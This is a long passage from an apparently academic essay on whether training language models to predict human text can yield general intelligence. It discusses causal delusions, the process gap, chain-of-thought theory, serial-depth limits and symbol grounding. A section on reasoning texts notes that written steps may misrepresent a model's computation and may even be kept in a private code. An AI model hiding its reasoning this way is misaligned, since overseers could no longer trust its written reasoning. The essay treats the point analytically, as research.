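When a base model generates text, it treats its own earlier output the same way it treats a human writer's. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) proves that this leads to false beliefs whenever the human writers knew something the model can't see.

Ortega and colleagues give an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that is trained on records of the expert's choices, but isn't told where the prize is, learns two correct facts: each box is chosen half the time, and the chosen box always contains the prize. When the model takes the expert's place, it picks a box at random, treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as it would the expert's, and predicts a prize with certainty, although the true probability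 is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a *delusion*. They illustrate it with an imaginary restaurant chatbot that announces cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that the menu has tacos, and then announces cheeseburgers again.

The same thing happens in the clinic. A model that imitates the doctors' prescriptions without seeing the patients would prescribe the drug to half of them at random. After writing "drug", it would infer that the patient was probably severely ill and forecast a 58% chance of recovery. The true chance for a patient picked at random is 70%.

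The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as *interventions*. The model updates its beliefs about what its action will cause, but not about what came before it. In the box example, its belief about the prize and its forecast both stay at one half. Over many rounds, the model guesses the situation, does what the expert would do in that situation, and revises the guess based only on the results. Ortega and colleagues show that under broad conditions its behaviour converges to the expert's.

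The remedy requires knowing which variable causes which, but processes with different causal orders can leave identical records. Suppose someone fills the boxes after the choice, always putting the prize in the chosen one. The joint probabilities of choice, prize location and outcome are the same as before, but now the model is right to predict that the chosen box holds the prize. Ortega and colleagues make this point about reversing the causal order, and it is a simple case of the causal hierarchy theorem.

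The damage depends on how much the writers knew that isn't in the text. Ortega and colleagues add that the delusion fades where the observations are rich enough to reveal the situation. In chess, for example, everything relevant to a good move is on the board, so a predictor of a grandmaster's moves can also play chess. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) uses this example, but argues that in most cases a model that predicts an expert well does not make a comparably capable agent. Human text ranges from textbook proofs, which include most of what the reader needs, to radiology reports, which depend on images that a text-only model never had. A model that writes such a report will go on to treat its own invented findings as established.

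### Experiments in the record

Supporters of the argument have a good reply, which is that text records interventions as well as passive observations. People write up clinical trials, describe how they fixed engines, and record what happened when they changed one line of a program. Suppose the corpus also contains a report of a trial in which researchers gave the clinic's drug to patients picked at random. In the clinic with hidden severity, the report gives recovery rates of 70% with the drug and 55% without it. In the clinic with coin tosses, it gives 58% with the drug and 70% without it. The two clinics now leave different text, and a perfect predictor of the report has to get the figures right.

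This greatly weakens the theorem as an objection to learning from text, since the theorem's gap between observing and intervening assumes that all the data are passive. Some of the gap remains, because a trial settles the question only for the drug and patients in that trial, and researchers choose which trials to run and which to publish. Trials also can't answer every counterfactual question. Rates of 70% with the drug and 55% without it are compatible with a drug that saves 15% of patients and harms nobody, or one that saves 45% and harms 30%. The clinic can't test this directly, because it can't both give a patient the drug and withhold it.

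A model might also learn from text how to run experiments, and then run its own. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested this with an artificial world of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed in every episode. An expert first set each variable in turn and watched what happened to the others. It then used what it had found to make one variable, named by a cue, as large as possible. The researchers trained a network only to predict the expert's actions.

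In the training episodes, D never affected E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, D was often the best means of raising E. The network had to discover this through its own experiments, and it achieved close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert strategy more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which relied only on correlations. In a larger version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The network learned to experiment only on those five, including with sets of variables that had not appeared in training.

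The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter base model. It could apply experimental strategies to new cases after seeing a few examples in its prompt, when those examples included explanations and reasoning. This is direct evidence that predicting text can teach a model something about how to find causes.

The network learned a method from passive data, but the method works only if the model can act. In follow-up tests, Lampinen and colleagues found that the network had to intervene rather than just watch. A model with only the clinic's notes would still not know whether the drug works, though it might know to propose a trial. The experts in these experiments were also unusual because they began each episode ignorant and learned everything from results that the network could see too. They therefore had no private knowledge that could cause the delusions Ortega and colleagues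 describe. A human expert who writes up a decision has usually drawn on years of experience that the write-up doesn't contain.

### A machine that looks everything up

A model could also match the record without containing anything like the process that produced it. The philosopher Ned Block gave the classic example in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour and store them all in a machine. Whenever a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and types its next line. The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block concluded that it has no intelligence of its own, since all the intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers.

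A table of only conversations that people have had would reproduce the record perfectly but have no reply to a new remark. Such a table clearly lacks the right function, so matching recorded outputs is not enough. Block's own table is much harder to dismiss, because it also covers conversations that nobody has had. It fails after the first hour, and it cannot account for anything that happens after the programmers finish. Within its hour, though, no examination of its answers could distinguish it from a thinking person. On the breadth reading of general intelligence, it would have to count as competent for that hour. On Chollet's reading, it would earn almost no credit, because the programmers supplied all of its skill in advance.

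No one could build a table of every possible conversation. If each word had only ten sensible successors, there would be 10⁸⁰ conversations of 80 words, about the number of atoms in the observable universe. A real model therefore has to compress, and supporters argue that the way to compress the outputs of reasoning is to reason. But a model can compress and still have a part that holds no information. In *Textual Belief States for World Models*, Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) study language models that write a summary of the situation in a text game and then predict what the player will see next. They prove that if the model can also consult the full history, it can predict perfectly even when its summary contains no information.

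When the model could see only the summary, accurate predictions became evidence that the summary was accurate. In two collections of text games, this restriction improved the quality of the summaries by up to 57% and left one-step prediction about as accurate as before. These models were trained with reinforcement learning, so the result is not about text prediction alone. But the proof applies to any predictor, and it means that low loss is weak evidence about what any one component represents.

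Mathematicians have found more encouraging results for networks of the usual form, which score each token by multiplying a list of numbers for the context by a list for the token. *All or None* examines what all such networks must have in common if they assign the same probabilities to text. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) assumes that hidden concepts generate the text and that the context affects the next token only through them. Under further conditions that it describes as mild, it proves that the network's internal numbers approximately encode the logarithm of each concept's probability given the context. This holds even when different concepts could have produced the same text.

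In that case the network recovers how likely each concept is, but not which one produced the text. Because the theorem assumes that the text came from such concepts, it can't rule out another kind of source. In the clinic example, it would assume that patients differ in severity, which the notes don't establish.

### Whether simplicity can choose

Some supporters concede that human text may fit many possible universes besides ours. They usually hope that a preference for simple explanations will select the right one, or one close enough. This works for addition, because "add the numbers" is a shorter rule than "add the numbers and drop all but the last two digits", and it is the rule most writers follow.

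Preferring the simpler account gives the wrong answer in the clinic example. The true account, with hidden severity, needs seven numbers: the share of severe patients, two rates of treatment and four rates of recovery. The false account, with coin tosses, needs only three. If each number takes 10 bits, the true account is about 40 bits longer. Solomonoff's predictor halves a program's weight for every extra bit, so it would give the false account roughly a trillion times more weight. Evidence would normally soon overwhelm such a bias, but every possible set of notes is equally probable under both accounts, so more notes don't change the ratio.

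How simple a rule is also depends on the language it is written in. On a machine that can hold only two digits at a time, dropping the hundreds takes no extra instructions, and proper addition requires a longer program. Theorists usually consider this a minor issue because enough data will make up for a poor choice of language. But more data can't do that when the rival processes leave the same text.

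A wider corpus can change which account is simpler. Human text contains records from thousands of clinics, textbooks explaining that doctors save strong drugs for sicker patients, and trials whose results disagree with routine notes. An account based on coin tosses would need a separate exception for nearly every drug. An account in which patients differ in severity explains all of this text and is much shorter. So a preference for simplicity is a reasonable guide when many different kinds of text depend on the same hidden cause, but a poor one if the cause affects only one kind. Whether human text is varied enough has to be checked for each task.

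A preference for simplicity also selects only among functions that fit, and the training objective determines what counts as fitting. In *CausalNTP*, Arpit (2026) built a small artificial world in which each variable gets its value from its causes, and the sign is then sometimes reversed at random, for example one time in ten. The training text lists variables in shuffled order, so a variable's effects may appear before it does. Those effects depend on the value after any reversal, so they indicate whether one occurred. Arpit proves that the best predictor uses them to achieve a lower training loss, but is worse at giving the value that the causes alone would have produced. Transformers trained on this text showed the same pattern.

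Using every available clue, whether it is a cause or an effect, is correct when the task is to predict what appears next. So even the simplest function that minimises the ordinary loss is not the causal one. Arpit proves that the simplest function is causal under a different objective, which trains the model to give the same noise-free answer when variables that are not direct causes change. To set up that training, someone must already know which variables are the causes.

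## Reasoning that people do not write down

The clinic's notes left out one fact about each patient, but most writing leaves out far more, namely the thinking that led to it. A half-page proof may have taken two years to find, yet it shows none of the failed approaches or the months spent on the wrong question. If human text contains mainly the results of reasoning and little of the reasoning, the record premise is much weaker than it looks.

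*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *process gap* for the difference between producing the outputs of cognition and carrying out its process. Generative models learn from products such as finished papers, published code and edited images, which Richardson and colleagues call traces. People rarely record their false starts, their colleagues' objections or the slow growth of their judgement, so the paper concludes that more traces can't close the gap. It argues that nobody learns to prove theorems just by reading completed proofs.

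They illustrate the gap with Centaur, a language model that other researchers fine-tuned on more than ten million choices people made in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices in new tasks better than models designed for those tasks. But it often still fits people's choices when experimenters remove the task instructions or make them misleading, which suggests that it doesn't use what the instructions mean. In the terms of the earlier sections, Centaur fits the record well but lacks the right function, because its predictions often don't change when the instructions do.

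Richardson and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that intelligence is the activity of trying, failing and revising, not a competence that one could infer from its results. If they are right, the argument from text prediction is beside the point. Someone who defines general intelligence by breadth of competence can reject this stronger claim but still has to address the one about the data. That claim depends on the word "rarely". Mailing lists, revision histories and question-and-answer sites do preserve some failed attempts, and a log of every attempt would itself be a trace, so the gap remains only where traces omit the process. Nobody has measured how much of the corpus omits it. Richardson and colleagues think that engineers could narrow the gap by designing systems that revise their understanding of a problem when something challenges it.

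### Thinking without words

Authors leave out many steps of their reasoning because their readers don't need them. Other steps may never have been in words. *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews evidence from neuroscience that thinking and language use different parts of the brain. Some of this evidence comes from people with severe aphasia, who have lost much of their vocabulary and grammar through brain damage. Many of them can still solve mathematical problems, plan, reason about causes, follow formal logic and work out what another person believes.

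Brain imaging of healthy people supports the same conclusion. A network of areas in the left hemisphere responds strongly when people understand or produce spoken, written or signed sentences. It doesn't respond this way to tasks that require reasoning without language. Mathematics, logic and unfamiliar problems engage a different network, and reasoning about other people's minds engages a third. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that no form of thought tested so far requires language.

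This conclusion applies to adults. Fedorenko and colleagues describe the evidence on whether language makes some thinking easier, or helps children learn to think, as complex and controversial. In a published reply, *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull argues that language creates thoughts and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. That may be true of some thoughts, but if reasoning in general takes place in language, it is hard to explain how the patients with aphasia could still reason.

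If reasoning takes place in some other form, written reasoning is a translation, which can leave things out but doesn't have to. Arithmetic produces no response in the brain's language areas, yet a written long division shows every step that matters, and the corpus contains plenty of numerals. Fedorenko and colleagues also regard language as a powerful means of passing on knowledge, as the record premise requires. Their evidence rules out treating the words on the page as the steps of thought, but it leaves open how many of those steps the words convey. The number probably varies a great deal between subjects such as algebra and chess.

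### Why missing steps matter

The *parity* problem shows what a learner loses when the steps are missing. Suppose that a corpus contains strings of 20 random bits, each followed by a 1 if the string has an odd number of ones and a 0 if it has an even number. Suppose also that the learner considers only rules that give the parity of some selection of the bits. There are 2²⁰ such rules, or about a million, and the correct one uses all 20 bits.

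A learner that has worked out 19 of the 20 bits is still right exactly half the time, because the last bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks, makes small changes that reduce the loss a little, but here no small change helps until almost everything is in place. Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, cites proofs that variants of gradient descent need a number of steps that grows as 2ⁿ for n bits. With 20 bits, a computer can try every selection, but with 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ selections, which is too many to try.

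Suppose the writers also write down the running parity after each bit. For the bits 1, 0, 1, 1 they write 1, 1, 0, 1. Each new value depends only on the previous value and the current bit, so there are four cases to learn. The learner also gets credit for every step it predicts correctly. A bit counts if the running parity changes when that bit is 1, so a handful of worked examples is enough to show which of the 20 bits count.

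The missing steps in this example contain no further information about the rule. Thirty strings with their answers are almost always enough to rule out every selection but the right one, because each string eliminates about half of the wrong selections that remain. A program that treats the strings as equations can find the right selection quickly. By the definition in the last section, a corpus of bare questions and answers is therefore complete for parity if the writers must have used some parity rule. But a network that learns by gradient descent still can't find the rule when the strings are long. In cases like this, unwritten reasoning makes the attainment premise much harder to satisfy but doesn't affect the record premise.

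### What written-out steps make possible

Malach proved how much a learner gains when the steps are written out. The proof uses a very weak model, a linear next-token predictor, which scores each possible token by adding up fixed weights for the tokens so far and then writes the token with the highest score. Such a model can't compute the parity of two bits, a and b, directly, but it can with one intermediate token. It first writes c, which is 1 if a + b is at least 2 and 0 otherwise. It then writes 1 if a + b − 2c is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. This is correct because a + b − 2c is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1 and 0 in every other case.

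Larger computations work the same way. Engineers can translate any program into a network of weighted votes like these, and the number of votes grows only moderately (as a polynomial) with the program's running time. If the corpus contains the result of every vote as a token, the model can easily learn each vote separately. When it generates text, it writes the results one after another until it reaches the answer. Malach proved that for any function a computer can compute efficiently, there is a dataset from which a linear next-token predictor will efficiently learn a close approximation.

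The model has to get every step right, because each one feeds into later steps. Malach's guarantee requires an error rate of no more than 0.005% per step for at least 95% of 1,000-step answers to be free of errors. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, later studied models that apply one fixed rule at every step, as a language model does with its parameters. They found that such a model does not necessarily need more training examples when there are more steps.

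Malach defines *length complexity* as the smallest number of tokens that a given type of model must write to compute every function in some family. More powerful models can take bigger steps and write less, but bigger steps are harder to learn. For example, a model that combines two bits at a time needs 19 steps to find the parity of 20 bits, while one that combines up to five at a time needs only five steps. But there are 190 pairs among 20 bits and 15,504 sets of five, so the learner has many more possibilities to search at each step, as a reader does when an author skips steps.

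Malach also trained a simple network on four-digit multiplication problems with detailed working. It gave the exact answer to 96.9% of problems it had not seen, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. A small transformer that Malach trained on the same kind of data got only 72% of individual digits right, so the network's design still mattered even with good data.

Malach concludes that if some computer program would be generally intelligent, then a simple next-token predictor could in theory learn to do what it does, given suitable data. This is probably the best formal result in favour of the attainment premise, but it depends entirely on the data. The dataset in the proof comes from a model that already simulates the target program and prints its internal steps. *Position: A Theory of Deep Learning Must Include Compositional Sparsity* (2025) likewise restates the theorem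 as a claim that such a dataset exists. To use the theorem here, a supporter would have to show that human text contains the steps of human thought in nearly this much detail. Multiplication tables and worked homework do, but most of the corpus is far less detailed.

### Steps that other people wrote down

A step that one author skips may be in another author's work. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example of a question about the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia's page on France names Paris as the capital but may not mention the city's climate, which is described on the page on Paris. A model can combine what it learned from the two pages by first writing that the capital is Paris.

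The benefit is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let A, B and C be three facts that are each true or false with equal probability. B matches A 90% of the time, C matches B 90% of the time, and C depends on A only through B. The corpus mentions A with B and B with C, but never A with C. Going through B, the probability that C matches A is

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

A model that estimates C directly from A has no data on that pair. Prystawski and colleagues prove that, for chains of this kind, the direct estimate is further from the truth than one that goes through the intermediate facts. They call this difference the *reasoning gap*. For the proof, they add a penalty that pulls estimates towards even odds where data are missing.

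They then tested the idea with small transformers. They built ten artificial worlds, each with 100 variables that influenced one another, and trained a model on a million samples from each. Each sample listed only variables from the same neighbourhood, and 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together. The models estimated these pairs much better when they first wrote out intermediate variables, even though they had to choose the variables themselves. When the samples covered almost all the variables at once, writing out intermediate variables made no substantial difference. When the samples grouped largely unrelated variables, the models did not reliably learn links that they could chain together.

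Writing steps also reduced the amount of training data needed. A model trained on neighbourhoods estimated the missing pairs very accurately after about 120 million tokens. A model that answered directly needed more than three times as much training to reach the same accuracy, even though its training data included those pairs.

This is a good reply to part of the process gap. Human text is mostly local, since a document usually covers a few related topics, and a model can link documents that no single writer linked. The corpus therefore needs to contain only the individual links, not whole chains of reasoning. But a model can't chain links that nobody wrote down, and every variable in the artificial worlds already had a name. Prystawski and colleagues note that people often reason with abstract principles, which makes it much harder to choose a useful next step. Some of the most important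 steps in human reasoning introduce a concept that no earlier document contained.

### How much a network can work out for one token

Supporters reply more directly by extending the earlier example of the physics professor. They argue that training a model to predict the next line of a proof forces it to reconstruct internally the steps the author left out. Even where this is true of a perfect predictor, a real network can do only a limited amount of sequential computation before it has to produce a token.

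Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measured this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a network's calculation into simple operations, such as adding two numbers, and allow any number of them to happen at the same time. *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of operations, between one readable token and the next, in which each operation has to wait for the previous one. For Google's openly released Gemma 3 models, they calculated upper bounds of 4,490 to 11,662 operations.

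Longer text hardly raises the limit. For the largest Gemma 3 model the bound is

11,322 + 20 log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text, so doubling the length adds only 20 operations. A transformer can start work on a problem while it processes earlier words, but information inside it moves only from lower layers to higher ones, and the number of layers is fixed. It can return a result to the bottom layer only by writing it down as a token and processing it again.

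A sequence of thousands of operations is long enough to fill many gaps in human writing. The parity of 20 bits needs a sequence of only about five, because a network can combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results. Parity is hard to learn for a different reason, so even a network with far more depth than it needs may fail to find the rule. Other problems need long sequences, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning under uncertainty, which a computer can solve reasonably quickly one step at a time. Most experts believe, though nobody has proved, that some problems of this kind are too hard for any network whose depth grows only as the logarithm of the input's length.

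If an author spent months on a chain of reasoning steps and published only the last line, a transformer may be unable to work out that line in the computation it does for one token, however much text it trained on. It could memorise the line, or learn that similar lines tend to appear in similar places. Either would lower its loss without giving it the author's reasoning. This limit comes from the transformer's design, not from prediction itself, since the depth of a recurrent network grows in proportion to the length of the text.

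### Training on inferred thoughts

A model can avoid this limit when it generates text by writing down its own intermediate steps. It cannot do this during ordinary training, because it must predict every recorded token immediately. Several research groups have therefore tried to add the missing reasoning to the training text.

An early method, *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024), had the seven-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B write a short thought after every token of ordinary web text. The model then predicted the following tokens both with and without the thought, and combined the two predictions. Training made a thought more likely if it improved the prediction more than other thoughts at the same place did. This is a form of reinforcement learning in which the only reward came from how well the model predicted human text.

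The thoughts helped most with tokens that were hard to predict. Without any training on the test tasks, the model's accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that thoughts would in principle give no advantage to a model that already predicted text optimally, so the gains are evidence of how far a real model was from that ideal. A successor, *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025), trains a model in stages to go back to predicting the next token directly, without written thoughts.

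In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat a web page as the compressed result of a longer process of thinking. They divided 480 million tokens of mathematical web text into passages of about eight sentences. For each passage, GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote out the background knowledge and reasoning that might have led to it. They then trained a small model, TinyLlama, on the passages together with these thoughts, using ordinary next-token prediction. They compared the result with other methods that also used eight billion training tokens. In the table below, MATH is a set of competition problems.

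| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The original 480 million tokens, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Eight billion tokens of new web text | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases that include reasoning steps | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Original passages with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

Adding thoughts to a small corpus helped more than making the corpus about sixteen times larger. This supports the idea that unwritten steps are a large part of why human text is hard to learn from. But GPT-4o-mini is a much stronger model than TinyLlama, and its thoughts contained knowledge from its own training. In another test, Ruan and colleagues separated the thoughts from their passages and mixed them with unrelated passages. The score fell to 20.2% on GSM8K but only to 22.4% on MATH. So for the competition problems in MATH, most of the gain came from training on more reasoning, and only a little came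 from keeping each passage with the reasoning behind it.

A further experiment relied less on the stronger model. Ruan and colleagues trained TinyLlama on a smaller set of GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, then had it write its own for a new corpus of 1.92 billion tokens. It proposed four thoughts for each passage and kept one at random, with probabilities in proportion to the weight

w = p(Z) p(X | Z) / q(Z | X).

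Here Z is the thought and X is the passage. A thought gets a high weight if it was plausible before the passage and makes the passage easy to predict. Dividing corrects for how likely the model is to propose the thought after seeing the passage. If two thoughts differ only in that one makes the passage four times as probable, the method keeps that one 80% of the time. The researchers retrained the original model on the chosen thoughts and repeated the procedure. The model improved for at least three rounds.

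The procedure selects thoughts that explain the text, whether or not the author had them. In one published example, a web page describes a statistical method and states that the data must first have an average of zero. The inferred thought explains why, in textbook prose. The page's author may instead have reached the point by making a mistake and correcting it, or by copying another page. Different processes can produce the same text, and this method chooses among them by how simple and predictive they are. It recovers a way of reaching the conclusion, which is enough to solve similar problems. It is less likely to recover failed attempts, because a thought about a failed approach does little to predict a page that never mentions it.

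### Whether written reasoning records the process

Even text that contains reasoning may not describe how the writer actually thought. People doing long division on paper need the written digits to continue, so the page records much of the process. But someone who writes up a decision a week later arranges the reasons for a reader, and may include some that played no part in the decision. A corpus mixes both kinds of writing, usually without labels to tell them apart.

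Researchers can check which sentences in a model's written reasoning affect later ones by changing the text and running the model again. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) describes such a test on DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, which write out reasoning before they answer and whose training included reinforcement learning as well as text prediction. The researchers removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning and recorded which later sentences changed in meaning. They then asked 80 people 50 questions about which of four sentences would change a given later sentence if removed.

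People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where at least half of them agreed, the popular answer was right only about 40% of the time. In one example, a problem about how far a man runs in 60-metre sprints, the model at some point writes that each sprint is 60 metres. The sentence that mattered was its proposal to break the problem down step by step, while an earlier sentence stating the distance made no difference.

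This result is less damaging than it first appears. The problem also stated the distance, so the model could still find it after the researchers removed one copy. The test therefore identifies sentences that influence what the model writes next, which need not be the ones that contain the facts. The problems were also so easy that both models solved all of them. Richardson and colleagues review studies that found written reasoning often misrepresents the calculation behind the answer, but they add that it helps the model reach the answer when a task is too hard to solve without it. This is expected, given the limit on serial depth.

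*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) explains how written steps can be essential to reaching an answer without explaining how it was reached. Its example is a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person has time to read the board, think and add one word. Only the words on the board carry over to the next interval, but they needn't show the thinking done in between, and they may be in a private code.

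In one mathematical example, a formula gives each number in the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 from all the earlier ones. A machine that computes the sixth number needs the first five, but the list doesn't include the formula. The machine could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Its notes would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, and they would be just as useful even though they don't mean what they appear to mean. Nothing forces a base model to invent such a code, since it learns to write what people write.

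The argument from text prediction doesn't require the written steps to be the ones the writer took. Malach's theorem requires only that each token follow from earlier ones by a rule the model can learn. A textbook proof may meet this condition even if its author found the last step first. The condition usually fails at lines such as "consider the following function", because nothing earlier on the page suggests that function over any other, even though everything after it follows easily. A model can learn from such proofs how to verify the later lines. To learn how mathematicians come up with the function, it would need either text in which they try several and explain why most failed, or a way to try some itself.

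## Whether words alone can carry meaning

A corpus that recorded every step of human reasoning would still consist only of words. Some philosophers and linguists conclude that a model trained only on text can learn how words relate to one another but not what they mean. If they are right, the record premise fails no matter how much people write down.

### The symbol grounding problem

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Looking up one symbol leads only to more symbols. Someone who already speaks another language might still manage it. Codebreakers have deciphered ancient scripts this way, because they know a first language and what the world is like. Harnad thinks someone with no first language could never begin.

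Harnad starts with the traditional computer program, which follows explicit rules that depend only on the shapes of its symbols. People can interpret those symbols, as they can the words in a book, but Harnad calls that interpretation "parasitic" on the meanings in people's heads. Since definitions lead only to more symbols, he concludes that at least some symbols must get their meaning from something that isn't a symbol.

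Harnad argues that words ultimately get their meaning through the senses. A child learns which visual features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and learns to call that category "horse". Once the child knows what "horse" and "stripes" mean, they can learn "zebra" from the words "a horse with stripes". So only a basic set of words needs this connection to the world, which is called *grounding*.

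Harnad's target was symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules. He treated neural networks as non-symbolic and hoped they would do the grounding. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that language models nevertheless face a similar problem. Their internal states are vectors (lists of numbers) rather than symbols, but the numbers come only from text. But a corpus contains much more than a dictionary does, because it also records what people choose to say, how often they say it, and what they say next.

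### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case against language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it excels at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

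The octopus handles small talk without difficulty. One day A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" stands for, but B used to answer such messages with praise, so the octopus does too. A is satisfied because A reads meaning into the reply. Then an angry bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus fails here, because useful advice requires connecting the words to actual bears and sticks.

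Their argument has four steps:

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form, which is the words themselves.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from examples of only one of the things it relates.
4. A system that hasn't learned meaning will fail at new tasks that depend on what words stand for.

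The octopus argument combines three questions: whether the octopus's word "bear" refers to bears, whether the octopus understands the word, and whether it can send advice that works. Only the third directly concerns competence. If the advice works, A survives regardless of what the octopus understood. Reference and understanding matter to the argument from text prediction only if a model without them performs worse, which Bender and Koller claim in their last step.

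The bear case is also less clear than it looks, because it depends on what people have sent over the cable. Two islanders may never have discussed weapons, but the internet contains survival manuals, accounts of bear attacks and long discussions of what one can do with a stick.

### What assertions reveal

Bender and Koller also discuss a learner that sees computer code but never sees what the code does. They acknowledge the objection that programmers write tests. A line that sets x to 3 may come before a line asserting that x equals 3. Because most such assertions are true, they are evidence of what the code means. Sentences such as "this cat is the cat that Mary owns" provide similar evidence about English.

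*Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) describes an imagined learner that can ask whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context and always gets the right answer. In a language where every expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in plain arithmetic, these answers are enough for the learner to tell which expressions are equal. For each expression, it goes through all possible strings, shortest first, until it finds one with the same value. It stops at "8" for both 2 + 6 and 5 + 3, so it can tell that they are equal.

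In most languages, however, the value of some expressions depends on context, as it does for pronouns and variable names. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of languages whose programs check whether a number n is less than a secret number M. n changes from program to program, while M stays the same and may be infinite. Suppose the learner tries every n up to 1,000 and the answer is always "true". M could be 1,001 or infinite, and a program with n = 5,000 would give different answers in the two cases. No finite number of questions lets the learner represent the check correctly in every context.

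Merrill and colleagues take this to support Bender and Koller, but the difficulty has little to do with a lack of senses. A person who ran the programs and watched the screen would also see finitely many results, and could not tell an infinite M from a very large one either. The standard is also very strict, because the learner is not allowed any errors. If n never exceeds a million, about 20 well-chosen questions are enough to learn everything that matters about M, because each can halve the remaining possibilities. The paper proves nothing about natural languages, though Merrill and colleagues expect them to be harder than code.

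### What speakers' choices reveal

*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) gives a more hopeful result about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. The proof starts with a simple speaker who picks at random among the sentences they believe.

Suppose half the speakers believe that John has one cat and half believe he has two. Each can say "at least one cat", say "at least two cats" or stop. Those who believe in one cat have two honest options, and those who believe in two have three. The probabilities of the possible pairs are:

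| What the speaker says first | What the speaker says next | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| At least two | At least one | ½ × ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/18 |
| At least two | At least two | ½ × ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/18 |
| At least one | At least two | ½ × ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/18 |
| At least one | At least one | ½ × ½ × ½ + ½ × ⅓ × ⅓ = 13/72 |

A speaker who has said "at least two" is as likely to add "at least one" as to say "at least two" again, because anyone who believes there are at least two also believes there is at least one. A speaker who has said "at least one" is more likely to repeat it than to add "at least two", which half the speakers think is false. In general, x entails y exactly when a speaker who has said x is as likely to continue with y as to say x again. A learner can check this from the probabilities of texts without knowing what the words refer to.

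Real people don't choose true sentences at random. The philosopher Paul Grice held that they try to be informative without saying more than they need to. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen model this with a speaker who believes w and produces a text z with a probability proportional to

exp(α I(z; w) − c(z)),

where I(z; w) is how much z tells a listener about w, c(z) is the cost of saying it, such as its length, and α is the weight the speaker puts on being informative. For these speakers, x entails y exactly when

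p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$),

where $ marks the end of a text. Each side compares the probability of adding y with the probability of stopping. If x already conveys y, then saying y after x is as pointless as saying y twice.

The 2021 and 2022 results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. In the 2021 result, the learner gets finitely many answers, doesn't know which of infinitely many languages it faces, and must handle expressions whose values change with context. In the 2022 result, it has the exact probability of every text, each sentence has a fixed meaning, and the writers follow a known rule. The 2022 theorem applies to a perfect predictor, so it does not settle the attainment premise.

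A real model would probably estimate these probabilities badly. The formula uses the probability that someone says the same thing twice in a row, which people seldom do, so errors in that estimate hardly affect the training loss. Counting sentences in a corpus is no better, because it requires so much text. Merrill and colleagues estimate that testing entailment this way takes about 10¹⁰ sentences for four-word sentences, roughly the training data of GPT-3, and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. But in an artificial language with only seven utterances, a simple model that predicts each utterance from the two before it separated entailed pairs from others better than chance.

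The 2022 theorem refutes the claim that form contains no information about meaning, at least for the kind of writers it assumes. But it doesn't establish the connection between words and the world that Harnad requires. "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat", and it still would if "cat" meant dog.

### Whether a model's words refer

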